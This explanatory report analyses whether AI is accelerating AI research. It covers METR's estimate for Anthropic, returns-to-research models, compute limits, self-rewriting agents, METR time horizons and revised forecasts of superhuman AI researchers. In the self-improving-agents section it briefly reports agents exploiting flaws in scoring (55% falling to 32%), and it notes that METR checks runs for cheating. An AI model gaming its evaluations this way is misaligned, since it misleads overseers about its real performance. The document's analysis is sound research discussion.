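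Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression a few weeks later, in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

The two statements are hard to reconcile if the recent gains include Argon's, which the company had explained without mentioning AI. They are easier to reconcile if AI is helping to keep progress steady. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, in which case a lab would need more and more research effort just to stay on its trend, and AI could supply that effort without pushing progress above the trend. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer results in mind, or may have been speaking less precisely than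 one would write in a technical report. He gave no measurement in the interview, so the October figures remain the better evidence about Google DeepMind's pace.

OpenAI's public evidence consists mostly of examples, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's work on kernels and its post-training of Luna. These are real contributions to AI R&D, but the weeks that researchers saved on Luna could have sped up the company's research a lot or hardly at all, depending on how many projects are like Luna and whether other projects were waiting on it.

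OpenAI has also set a formal threshold, which is higher than Anthropic's. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, one sign of the highest level of risk from self-improvement is that OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A company that had doubled its speed would have passed Anthropic's threshold or come close to it, but would be far short of OpenAI's.

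### Do the companies differ, or do their measures?

The published figures measure several different things, even within one company.

| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Growth of its capability index since October 2025, compared with before (METR) | 1.9 times as fast |
| Anthropic | Staff estimates of their own speed with the best internal model | About 12 times as fast |
| Anthropic | Lines of code per engineer per day | 8 times as many |
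| Anthropic | Share of AI R&D work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 26% in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Growth of its capability index | No significant speed-up |
| Google DeepMind | Share of code changes that need a person to steer or contribute | About 88% |

The two companies' shares of work aren't comparable. Google DeepMind's figure implies that AI makes about 12% of code changes without a person steering or contributing, while Anthropic's 26% is a share of research work. Google DeepMind might also treat the high-level supervision allowed in Anthropic's figure as steering, which would exclude such work from the 12%.

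The two capability indexes are more comparable, but they still disagree. Each company chooses the benchmarks in its own index. METR's result depends on unreleased models and on a starting period that may have been slow for Anthropic. Under other assumptions about the scale, METR's estimate falls as low as 1.1, which another company might well describe as no significant speed-up. Differences in measurement could therefore explain much of the disagreement.

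Part of Anthropic's acceleration might also come from catching up. Suppose the best model from any developer improves by a steady 15 points a year. A company that gains 12 points a year falls behind. If it then gains 21 in the year it catches up, its own pace has risen by a factor of 1.75, although the frontier's pace has not changed. METR's figure of 1.4 with all developers included suggests that catching up does not explain all of the acceleration, but it is consistent with Anthropic's increase being larger than the industry's.

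There are also good reasons to expect real differences between companies. Anthropic may have had better models for research work, given its staff more access to them or reorganised its teams around agents earlier. The same model could also help more at a company with more computing power, because an agent that proposes ten times as many experiments is most useful where processors are free to run them. Delays in reading and writing data, slow approvals and large existing codebases could all slow one company more than another, and the public figures don't separate these causes.

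Anthropic's research seems to have accelerated, probably to between about 1.3 and 2.5 times its earlier pace, and AI seems to explain much of the increase. METR's judgement deserves more weight than either company's statements about itself, because METR had access and is willing to criticise the company, though most of its best evidence is not public. The case that Google DeepMind has seen no comparable change is weaker, because no outside group has published a similar study of its records. Settling the question would require one evaluator to score the released and unreleased models of several companies on the same benchmarks, with the same starting date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have both said they support outside evaluators having access like that of employees.

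## Could faster AI research feed on itself?

METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, but this doesn't show whether it will keep rising. Better models speed up research and faster research produces better models, though each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Which effect is stronger depends on a few quantities that are hard to measure.

### Speeding up part of the work

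Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 40 days of that work ten times as fast. Those 40 days shrink to 4, the other 60 stay as they were, and the project takes 64 days. The team is now 100/64, or about 1.6, times as fast. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Even if AI instantly did its 40 days of work in a 100-day project, the other 60 days would limit the speed-up to about 1.7 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

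| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI makes it ten times as fast | Speed-up if AI makes it instant |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The last few per cent of the work have the largest effect on the speed-up. Automating 99% of the work instead of 90% raises the maximum speed-up tenfold, so a company could automate most of its research and still see only a modest speed-up.

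The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of work, but researchers can change the mix. If code takes much less time to write, they can try ten rough versions of an idea instead of thinking for a week about which one to build. Economists often describe this flexibility with a Cobb–Douglas function, in which the same tenfold gain on 40% of the work produces an overall gain of 10^0.4, or about 2.5. The overall gain is therefore 1.6 or 2.5, depending on how easily people can rearrange their work.

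Neither figure involves any feedback. If the AI never improved, the team would simply stay 1.6 or 2.5 times as productive.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra starts from the other end and asks how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the company's overall pace. Cotra measures overall progress by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Say that software and compute each contribute one unit of growth a year, or two in total. To double the total to four while compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three, so it must progress three times as fast. In general,

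required software speed-up = 1 + 1 / (software's share of past progress)

Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3 corresponds to a software share of two thirds to one half. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth in training compute of four to five times a year and an older estimate that software efficiency triples each year. Those rates imply a software share of about 42% and a required speed-up of 3.4. Under a newer estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold each year, the required speed-up falls to about 2.7.

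The next step is from software to labour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so making them faster is only part of what software progress requires. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

software progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute keeps growing as before, tripling the rate of software progress requires a ninefold uplift in labour. Because METR's estimate is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of the acceleration, Cotra uses a wider range of 2 to 3 times for software progress, which implies a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

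The equal weights matter a great deal here:

| Required software speed-up | Uplift if labour counts for 70% | Uplift if labour counts for 50% | Uplift if labour counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 9 | 39 |

These figures apply only at the moment when progress speeds up. Researchers who find improvements faster also use up the easy ones faster, so the uplift has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Suppose that software efficiency tripled every year before the speed-up, and that research effort had to triple every year to sustain this. At twice the pace, efficiency grows ninefold a year, and so must effort. Hiring and new chips still supply a threefold increase, so AI has to supply another threefold increase a year, or about 1.7-fold in six months. Since labour counts for half, it has to rise by the square of that, which is threefold,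 so the uplift must go from 4 to 12 within six months. For software to progress 2.5 times as fast, the uplift would have to rise from about 6 to about 32 over the same six months.

Allowing for this, Cotra settles on a very uncertain uplift of about 10 today, which means much more than giving every researcher nine colleagues.

If the acceleration compounds, what Cotra calls the "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. Compounding requires each round of better AI to raise research output by more than enough to offset the extra difficulty of the next round.

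### Returns to research

Economists summarize this race with a single number, the returns to research (r), which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain r with a toy model. AI does all of the research, the number of chips is fixed, and each AI researcher writes one paper a month. Whenever software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The table shows four rounds of their two cases. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one case, and 1.5 times as many in the other.

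| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, fading case | Months | Papers needed, accelerating case | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and progress fades. In the second, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and the doublings come so quickly that infinitely many would fit into eight months. No real process could do that, so something outside the model would have to limit the growth first.

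To double software efficiency, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), while the number of researchers doubles. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 this equals 1 and progress is steady. Above 1 the doublings speed up, and below 1 they slow down. In the long run, the fading case in the table has an r of about 0.63 and the accelerating case about 1.7.

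Gains can still be large when each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Those five doublings produce about a 30-fold gain in a bit under a year, which Forethought considers roughly similar to today's yearly growth from software and hardware together. If r is 3, the four doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

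### What is r for AI?

To estimate r, researchers compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the effort behind it. Epoch AI did this for image recognition and got 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These figures mostly leave out better prompting, scaffolds and fine-tuning, as well as abilities that older models lacked. Allowing for both, Forethought put r at about 1 to 4. It then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 because researchers also had more computing power every year, and some of the progress attributed to their work may have come from that.

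Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler calculation. Software efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year, so r is about ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. With other estimates they cite for software efficiency, r would be about 2.1 for a tenfold yearly gain and about 0.8 for a 2.5-fold gain, which is one estimate for initial training alone at the largest scale.

Recent data could lower the estimate of r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the company finds the models useful, but research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If effort grew fivefold a year and software efficiency still tripled, r would be only 0.7.

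All of these estimates are based on little evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds the signs of high returns suggestive but very uncertain, and calls for experiments instead of more curve fitting. A company could, for example, give randomly chosen teams more staff or more processors and compare their progress. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

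In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson also estimates about a 60% chance that a software-only acceleration would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

### How strong is the loop today?

The toy model assumes full automation, so that doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce. While people still do much of the work, a better model adds less. Cunningham and colleagues therefore break the loop into three links and multiply their strengths:

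strength = r × (research effort gained per point of capability) × (capability points gained from better software)

A strength above 1 means what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even if the company adds no people or chips. They set r at 1 and measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index. From how the index has responded to training compute, they estimate that each doubling of software efficiency should raise it by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain must double research effort, as in the toy model at r = 1, which works out at about 15% more effort per point.

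They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which is 9% per point when compounded over those 16 points. These numbers imply a loop strength of about 0.56.

A loop of this strength can't run on its own, but it still amplifies other inputs. If hiring and new chips add 1% to software efficiency, the better models add another 0.56%, which adds another 0.32%, and so on:

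1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

The total is 2.3% instead of 1%, so Anthropic's pace could have doubled because of AI without any runaway process. In that case, the faster pace would last only as long as the company kept adding people and chips.

The futurist Naam (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam uses the same economic model, but its published calibration implies that about 1.7 times as strong would be enough. Most of the difference can come from how much one trusts the staff's fourfold estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues themselves consider very likely too high. If labour counts for only half of research effort, a fourfold uplift doubles the effort, and the loop would have to be 3.6 times as strong. If effort rose by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6 over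 those 16 points, the required strength would fall in Naam's range.

Naam also argued in the essay that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published five weeks later, weakens that argument. It doesn't settle how strong the feedback loop is, because even a weak loop can amplify progress. Naam expects AI to improve very quickly by the standards of almost any other technology, and disputes only that there will be a sudden explosion.

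The strength may also be rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But a rough check of recent data shows no clear increase. Between April and October 2026, Anthropic staff's estimates rose from about 4 to about 12. If the company's index rose by 14 points in those six months, as its recent trend suggests, the gain was about 8% per point, close to the earlier 9%. This evidence is weak because it relies on staff estimates. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the nine economists behind the paper, call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

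### Would experiments run out of chips?

An automated workforce could grow much faster than the supply of processors it needs for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour grows, every estimate of r halves. An r of 2 would fall to 1, which gives steady progress rather than acceleration. If labour and compute are even harder to substitute for each other, extra researchers soon add nothing, because they are all waiting for the same processors.

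Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labor and computing power can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave conflicting answers. The answer depends largely on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. If they do, a company with a fixed number of chips can run fewer and fewer experiments as its models grow.

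Forethought's main reply is that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need. If training a model of a given quality takes half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of that quality. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI systems might also choose experiments better than people do, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on TasteVal.

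But some improvements work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that software for initial training improved 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once they needed more compute than was available. However, researchers may have found large-scale improvements because growing companies needed them. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look for other kinds, as university groups with small budgets already do.

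In practice, the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. This adds a second feedback loop, which is slower than the first because companies have to build data centres and find power for them.

### Training runs that take months

The accelerating case in the toy model fits infinitely many doublings into eight months. If each doubling requires a new model that takes two months to train, only four fit. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the general point that, however fast the gains grow, capability can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless the time each cycle of the loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.

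With a fixed generation time, efficiency can't become infinite by a finite date, but it can grow so fast that few people living through it would notice the difference. If each new model takes three months, and successive models improve efficiency by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, the total gain after a year is 1,024-fold.

Companies could also use efficiency gains to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, would let a company train its next model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Changes to scaffolds, prompts and the code that runs a model don't require a new training run. I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" could therefore begin with a series of quick software changes between slower model generations. However, the public evidence on how far such changes can go without a new model is not very encouraging.

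### Do agents use up the easy gains?

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot clears the low branches quickly and cheaply, but leaves the high ones to people. METR tested this on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. By the contestants' estimates, human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agent's first improvements cost less than that, but it stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars. The results come from a single run of the agent, so another might have gone further.

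A plateau for one model doesn't limit its successor, which may find improvements that the earlier model couldn't. The feedback loop depends on how many new improvements each generation can find, and METR would have to repeat the test with several generations of models to measure this.

Some parts of the system also have little room left for improvement. If a kernel already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed. Improving only some parts of the system limits the overall gain, just as automating only some of the work does. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI nearly eliminates what one of them needs, efficiency at most doubles. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which whatever AI can optimise improves rapidly until the remaining parts hold back progress.

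Spurts of progress will probably come first where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or in making models cheaper to run. That progress might not carry over to abilities that are harder to check, such as judging which research question matters. Research may need those abilities too, in which case their slower progress would eventually slow the feedback loop. But a system that is very good at narrow optimisation might discover a better learning method, which would help with those abilities too.

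### Agents that rewrite themselves

AutoSOTA improves other people's models but does not change its own code. Several recent systems do improve themselves, which allows a more direct test of whether later rounds of self-improvement produce gains as large as the early ones.

In AIDE², a system from Weco AI, an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent that works on machine-learning and programming tasks. The system keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on data that the inner agent never sees. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* reports that an eight-day run produced 99 rewrites. Seven of them set a new record, the first at step 2 and the last at step 85, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

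Five of the seven records came in the first half of the run and two in the second. Luck alone would produce a similar pattern, though it looks like diminishing returns. If 100 agents were equally good and their scores varied at random, the agents after the first would set 4.2 new records on average, further and further apart. Two more runs produced two and four records. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore poor evidence that the agent improved.

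Tests on four benchmarks not used in the selection are much better evidence. The final agent beat the original on all four and matched or beat the engineers' agent. However, the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four, so the second half of the run did not consistently improve the agent. In a separate test, the agent's rate of exploiting flaws in the scoring fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for that.

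During the main run, AIDE² got better at research tasks, but the outer agent making the improvements stayed the same. For the loop to feed on itself, improved agents must also be better at making further improvements. When Weco's researchers put an evolved agent in the outer role, it also found rewrites that passed the test. The results were too noisy, and further runs too expensive, to tell whether it did so better than the engineers' agent.

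ELITE, a method for agents that write software, avoids much of the testing. According to *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the agent builds several versions of itself, each with a different improvement. It then reads their code and combines the compatible ideas into one successor. Simple checks confirm that the new agent runs, but the method doesn't use scores on real tasks to choose it. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) gives the paper's results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems. ELITE raised the original agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two older methods that test every candidate reached 86.7% and 88.3%, but took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long. The model inside the agent stayed the same, so the whole gain came from the scaffold.

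*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) goes further by letting models edit the numbers they have learned. A model with 27 billion parameters compared its internal activity on answers it finished and answers where it ran out of space. It found a pattern that distinguished the two and weakened that pattern by 5% in one layer. Its accuracy on new mathematics problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, according to Huxiu. The researchers had chosen the problems and the statistical test in advance, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

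In the researchers' examples, the original model kept reasoning until it hit the limit, while the edited one went through the same steps, stopped and gave the right answer. The edit seems to have corrected the model's failure to stop more than it added new ability, and this kind of gain ends once every answer finishes in time. Huxiu also reports eight consecutive rounds of improvement, though the gains could have shrunk each time. Self-editing made smaller models worse. A model with 9 billion parameters fell from 47.5% to zero, and one with 4 billion could no longer solve any problem in its own tests. Self-editing may therefore become useful only above a certain level of ability.

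The work on ELITE and the self-editing model has not shown that an improved system is better at finding the next improvement. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise finds no study in which progress on research tasks led to lasting gains in the ability to do research. A slightly more positive survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reports that some systems have improved how they produce later updates, but only in limited settings.

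Cost is a further obstacle. *The RSI Tax* (2026) counts the tokens that four self-improvement methods used on software and command-line tasks:

| Method | Tokens spent on self-improvement | Share spent on checking candidates |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 49 million | 0% |
| Meta-Harness | 1,649 million | 75% |
| RRSI | 1,771 million | 94% |
| EvoSkill | 2,103 million | 78% |

Three of the methods used at least three quarters of their tokens to check whether a change had helped. A cleverer agent that used no tokens to come up with ideas would reduce EvoSkill's token use by only 22%, and RRSI's by 6%. For each round to use far fewer tokens than the last, the agent would have to propose fewer bad changes or need less testing to recognise the good ones. ELITE is one attempt at this. Huxiu reports that simple baselines in the study saved 66% to 71% of the tokens, so for many tasks a company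 may do better not to run the loop.

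## How should these results change forecasts of AI progress?

High scores on research tasks sound like a sign that AI will soon automate its own development. But a result supports an early date only if it would be more likely in a world where full automation is near than in one where it is far off. Bayes' rule puts this into numbers:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if near / chance of the result if far)

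An impressive score can leave a forecast almost unchanged if it was likely whether automation is close or far off. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do all the research at a leading company within two years and a 75% chance that this will take ten years or more, ignoring the years in between for simplicity. A result that had a 95% chance in the first case and an 80% chance in the second should raise the 25% to only 28%. A result with chances of 60% and 15% should raise it to 57%.

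### Reproducing and improving papers

Qwen3.8-Max's 93.0% on PaperBench Code-Dev is weak evidence either way about whether full automation of AI research and development is near. If it were near, agents would write convincing code for almost any machine-learning paper, but they could easily do that even if it were far off, as long as some other part of research stayed hard.

Failures can be more informative than successes, because a company can't hand all its research to agents that are unable to repeat a known experiment. A low rate of complete reproduction is therefore evidence against full automation being near, but how strong that evidence is depends on the field. The 13.98% rate on PaperBenchX comes from tasks such as simulating antennas and calculating the properties of materials, which an AI company rarely needs. The same rate on large machine-learning experiments would be much stronger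 evidence.

AutoSOTA's improvements to 105 papers, like the Code-Dev score, are weak evidence about whether full automation is near. An agent with working code, a fixed measure and a dozen tries will often find an improvement even if full automation is far off. New methods that keep their advantage on larger models would be better evidence, since they should become common if automation is near. Few have appeared in public tests, and the agents in InnovationEval did not find one. This is only slight evidence that automation is far off, because two years leaves time for several more generations of models.

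### Task time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It reflects the difficulty of the tasks rather than the time the agent spends on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. In a simple form, the curve is

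P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. METR also reports the 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as it stood in early October 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
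| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

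Mythos Preview's two horizons imply a b of about 0.8. With that value, the curve predicts that the model would complete 34% of tasks that take a person 40 hours, but would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about three minutes. The three-minute figure is a rough extrapolation, because METR does not have enough very short tasks to measure such high reliability. Still, a horizon of two working days doesn't mean that a company can hand over two days of work without checking it.

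A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model can succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why the longest tasks are hard to measure

In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview was already above that limit. The suite contains few very long tasks, and Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for these are more often guesses than measurements. Measuring them properly is expensive. If three experts each spent a 160-hour month on one task, METR would pay for 480 hours of work to get one data point.

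With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis have large effects. According to METR (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. The 50% and 80% horizons can also grow at different rates. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4 and the 80% horizon by a factor of only 1.4. One participant in a discussion of *METR Time Horizons* notes that the two had historically moved together, and passes on a friend's suggestion that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.

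The human completion times are also uncertain, but METR's analysis treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The trend could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because it would then underestimate how long those tasks take a typical expert.

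Some doublings in the length of tasks that AI can complete are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the earlier growth in time horizons may have been easy for this reason, and the same rate of doubling on longer tasks would be a bigger achievement.

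METR tried to extend the scale in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on public models. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*. METR estimated how long people would need for these tasks, so the problem of guessed human times remains.

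### From hours to a date

To turn a horizon into a forecast, someone has to decide how fast it will grow and how long it must be before AI can do all the research. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the historical figure at about 210 days, or seven months, and the figure for 2025 at about 135 days. Starting from Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours in April 2026, simple extrapolation gives these dates:

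| Horizon required | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2028 | April 2030 |
| Five working years (10,000 hours) | May 2029 | August 2031 |

The forecast dates depend more on the required time horizon than on where Mythos Preview falls within its wide interval. At the faster rate, starting from 8.5 hours instead of 17.4 delays every date by about four months, and starting from 55.1 hours brings every date forward by less than seven months. Raising the required horizon from a month to five years delays the date by two years at the faster rate and by more than three at the slower one.

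Nobody knows the required horizon. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used horizons in its forecasting model until this uncertainty became too great a problem. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, and that people disagree strongly about whether horizon doublings will keep getting faster. They now prefer to extrapolate the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, minus 1 so that no benefit counts as zero. Going from 1.5 times as fast to twice as fast is then a doubling, from 0.5 to 1. This quantity is closer to what they want to predict, but harder to measure.

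Horizons would keep rising for some time whether automation was near or far, so the trend alone is weak evidence for either case. Performance outside the suite may be better evidence. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can grade them, while real projects depend on context and judgement. In one of the new judgement tasks that Newsroom America describes, models designed evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If agents were about to take over whole research programmes, one would expect at least a few useful designs by now. Even in programming, automatic tests can overstate the quality of an agent's work. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that passed one benchmark's automatic tests.

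*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons estimated from models' benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months at four months per doubling, which would delay a forecast but not invalidate it. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would suggest that the benchmark tasks leave out skills that real research needs.

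### The forecasts of November 2026

The pace of AI R&D inside companies is the most direct evidence for forecasters. If full automation were near, AI should already be speeding up the leading companies, and the effect should keep growing. If it were far off, a company might see no change, as Google DeepMind reported, or speed up once and then settle at the new pace. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has about doubled is therefore better evidence that full automation is near than any benchmark score, but even a weak feedback loop can produce one doubling. A second measurement in six months would be more informative than the first because it would show whether the pace is still increasing.

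Forecasters shortened their timelines before there was a second measurement. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, five days after METR's result, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at almost everything before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

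In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's model still relied on time horizons then. The August update changed little.

Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single reason for the November revision. From METR's estimates, they calculate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Their own model had given this a chance of less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings. They then used several methods to extend recent trends:

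| Method | Predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
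| Apply Tom Davidson's toy model of a software-only acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of their full model with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The six methods give fairly similar dates, but they share much of their evidence. Several rely on Anthropic's data, its staff's estimates, or METR's reading of the company's records. Davidson's model assumes a software-only acceleration, whose likelihood is disputed. Because the methods start from the same few measurements, they would agree even if those measurements were wrong.

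A very surprising estimate also deserves some suspicion. Suppose METR would report something like a doubled pace 70% of the time if AI had produced a 1.7-fold acceleration, and 15% of the time if the effect was smaller. Someone who had given that acceleration a 4% chance should raise that chance to about 16%. To move as far as Lifland and colleagues did, a forecaster must also lose confidence in the old model. They looked for its flaws, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

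None of the methods in the table uses the rate at which agents reproduce or improve published papers. These results could still have influenced someone's general impression, and METR's suite includes some machine-learning research tasks, but the numbers that changed the forecast were one company's internal figures.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's report also moved many other people towards shorter timelines. Two weeks after it appeared, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027. If ten people revise their forecasts after reading the same report, an outsider would be wrong to count the revisions as separate confirmations, because they all rest on one report, and most of its key evidence is not public.

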